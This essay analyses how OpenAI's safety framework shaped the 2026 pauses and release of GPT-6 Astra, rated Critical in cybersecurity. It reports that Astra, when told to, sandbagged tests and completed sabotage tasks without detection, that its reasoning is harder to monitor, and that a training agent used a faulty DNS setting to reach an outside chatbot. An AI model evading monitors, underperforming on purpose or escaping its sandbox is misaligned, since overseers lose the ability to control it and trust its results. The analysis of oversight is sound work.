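OpenAI worried most about reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores, because the model can use tools and take actions while it learns. OpenAI acknowledged "great cost and delays" to its research, on top of the roughly 20% extra computing its monitoring required. According to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026), the company had never before paused any part of its development over safety.

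OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence for the final rating. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, staff built a new test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a browser component, that had become public more recently. Astra did far better on it than OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a well-protected browser and took control of the computer running it. It also turned an ordinary account on a well-protected operating system into one with full control.

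The threshold refers to "many" such systems, but these examples cover one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI's experts still had to judge how widely the results would apply. The rating looks sound, because a model that can do this to heavily defended software can very probably do it to weaker targets.

### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

OpenAI paused the Astra work that did not meet the new security rules and continued the rest, including smaller training runs. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework, and Forlini also wrote that the framework had committed the company to a pause.

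The framework does not make clear whether a partial pause was enough. It requires a halt when a model is Critical, but only "additional safeguards" when OpenAI forecasts that a model will become Critical. Until September 1, OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out the Critical level, and by the time it gave Astra that rating, it had set its standards. On a narrow reading, OpenAI complied, but a reader who took "halt further development" at face value would have expected more than a partial pause. Anthropic's 2024 rule on the burden of proof had avoided this problem.

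It is also unclear how much of the slowdown the framework caused. In August, OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", but on September 1 it linked the two-week training pause to the Hugging Face incident and the need to secure its research systems. The restrictions on Astra are easier to trace to the framework, because OpenAI announced them the day after its staff concluded they could not rule out the Critical level. The framework also gave managers a public reason for an expensive decision. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive, as saying "we always said we would take action" if capabilities outpaced safety.

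### Writing the standard while the model waited

OpenAI described the safeguards a Critical model needs in the same post where it concluded that Astra had them. It gave two requirements, neither with a number. The safeguards must "robustly prevent" criminals from using the model for serious attacks, and they must quickly detect and contain harmful actions that the model takes on its own initiative.

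In tests where people tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but the results are hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the pass mark was 90%, 99% or never fixed. If each attempt were independent, an attacker who made ten would have about a 59% chance of getting past the refusals at least once (1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59). The attacker would still face the classifiers, account monitoring and limits on who can use the most advanced hacking functions. A useful standard would set a maximum failure rate for all these layers combined.

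OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol through its written reasoning, a safeguard the company partly relies on. Astra has more control over what it writes there and is less likely to write down anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI stresses that testers had asked for evasion in most of these cases, and that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than its predecessor. The critical review *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* treats some of this good behaviour as a possible warning sign. Because no limit had been fixed in advance, OpenAI could report the decline in this safeguard and release the model on the same day without having to explain why the decline was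 acceptable.

Writing the standard late does have some advantage, though. One of OpenAI's most informative tests came directly from the Hugging Face incident. Staff took the hardest tasks from the evaluation in which the agents had escaped, and placed tempting targets in the surrounding systems to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing its work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, attacked the targets in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. Someone drafting Critical safeguards in April 2025 probably wouldn't have thought of this test.

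OpenAI limited the consequences of a mistake by releasing GPT-6 Astra in stages. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations received the model first, and that paying customers would follow within days. That left little time to discover a problem, but OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking functions to a smaller group of testers.

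### A rewrite that has not appeared

OpenAI announced on August 18 that it would rewrite the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that most of the document dated from 2023 and that models were now reaching thresholds that were hypothetical when it was written. The company wanted the new version to cover training as well as release, and to reflect the settings where models operate.

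By early December 2026, OpenAI had not published the updated framework, so it missed its own expectation of doing so before any model became Critical. It has since released two more models under the old framework. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that both models, released on November 17, are also Critical in cybersecurity and that one is now High in self-improvement, which brings OpenAI closer to triggering a second "halt further development" clause.

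OpenAI has published parts of a replacement. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. It treats full safety cases as a distant goal, because each new level of ability brings complications that don't arise with aircraft or nuclear plants. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 18, describes which safeguards the company relies on at each stage. During research, when the company cannot yet trust a model to behave, it depends mainly on isolation and monitoring. Once employees use the model for real work outside the isolated systems, the company depends more on the model's training.

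The new practices have already caused another pause, according to the Japanese newspaper article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). On September 20, an agent in training found a faulty setting in the service that translates internet names into addresses, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Monitors noticed within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but the work stopped only after two and a half hours. If this counted as a serious alert, that was well over the 30-minute limit OpenAI had set in August. The company then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two independent barriers. It has since built a central control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

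This pause lasted about as long as the summer one, but it followed a detected escape, not a capability threshold. OpenAI needed working monitors, most of which it had acquired after the July break-in, and a willingness to stop.

### What the early texts caused

| Case | Written beforehand | Decided later |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ASL-3 | The results that safeguards had to achieve, and a duty to have them in place | The methods, and whether the standard covered insiders |
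| Anthropic's higher levels | A general expectation of protection against states, and an implied duty to wait for it | To withdraw the duty before a model clearly crossed the thresholds |
| OpenAI's Critical level | The ability that mattered, and a halt until the company had set standards | The standards, which work to stop and for how long |

Anthropic's early text had its clearest effect where it set a difficult but reachable target, which gave engineers a deadline and got their colleagues to cooperate. OpenAI's text set no such target, so it could not prompt anyone to build Critical safeguards in the 16 months before they were needed for Astra. It did establish that this kind of ability called for an immediate response, and OpenAI responded within a day.

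Neither record shows that a written promise can delay a company for long. OpenAI resumed its large training run three weeks after the August 7 announcement, and Astra reached its first customers six days later. Anthropic foresaw a delay that might last years and removed the obligation. These are only two companies, but the pattern fits their incentives, because each extra month of waiting costs more and gives managers a stronger reason to change the promise.

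A more detailed text does not guarantee more caution either. In August 2026, while OpenAI had training on hold, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require a pause if staff followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios saw this as a reversal of the companies' usual roles. The companies' different responses may simply reflect differences between their models, or OpenAI's recent serious accident, which also makes it harder to credit OpenAI's pause to its framework. By Karnofsky's account, Anthropic built its classifiers mainly because of a published promise, so ASL-3 is better evidence that such promises can work.
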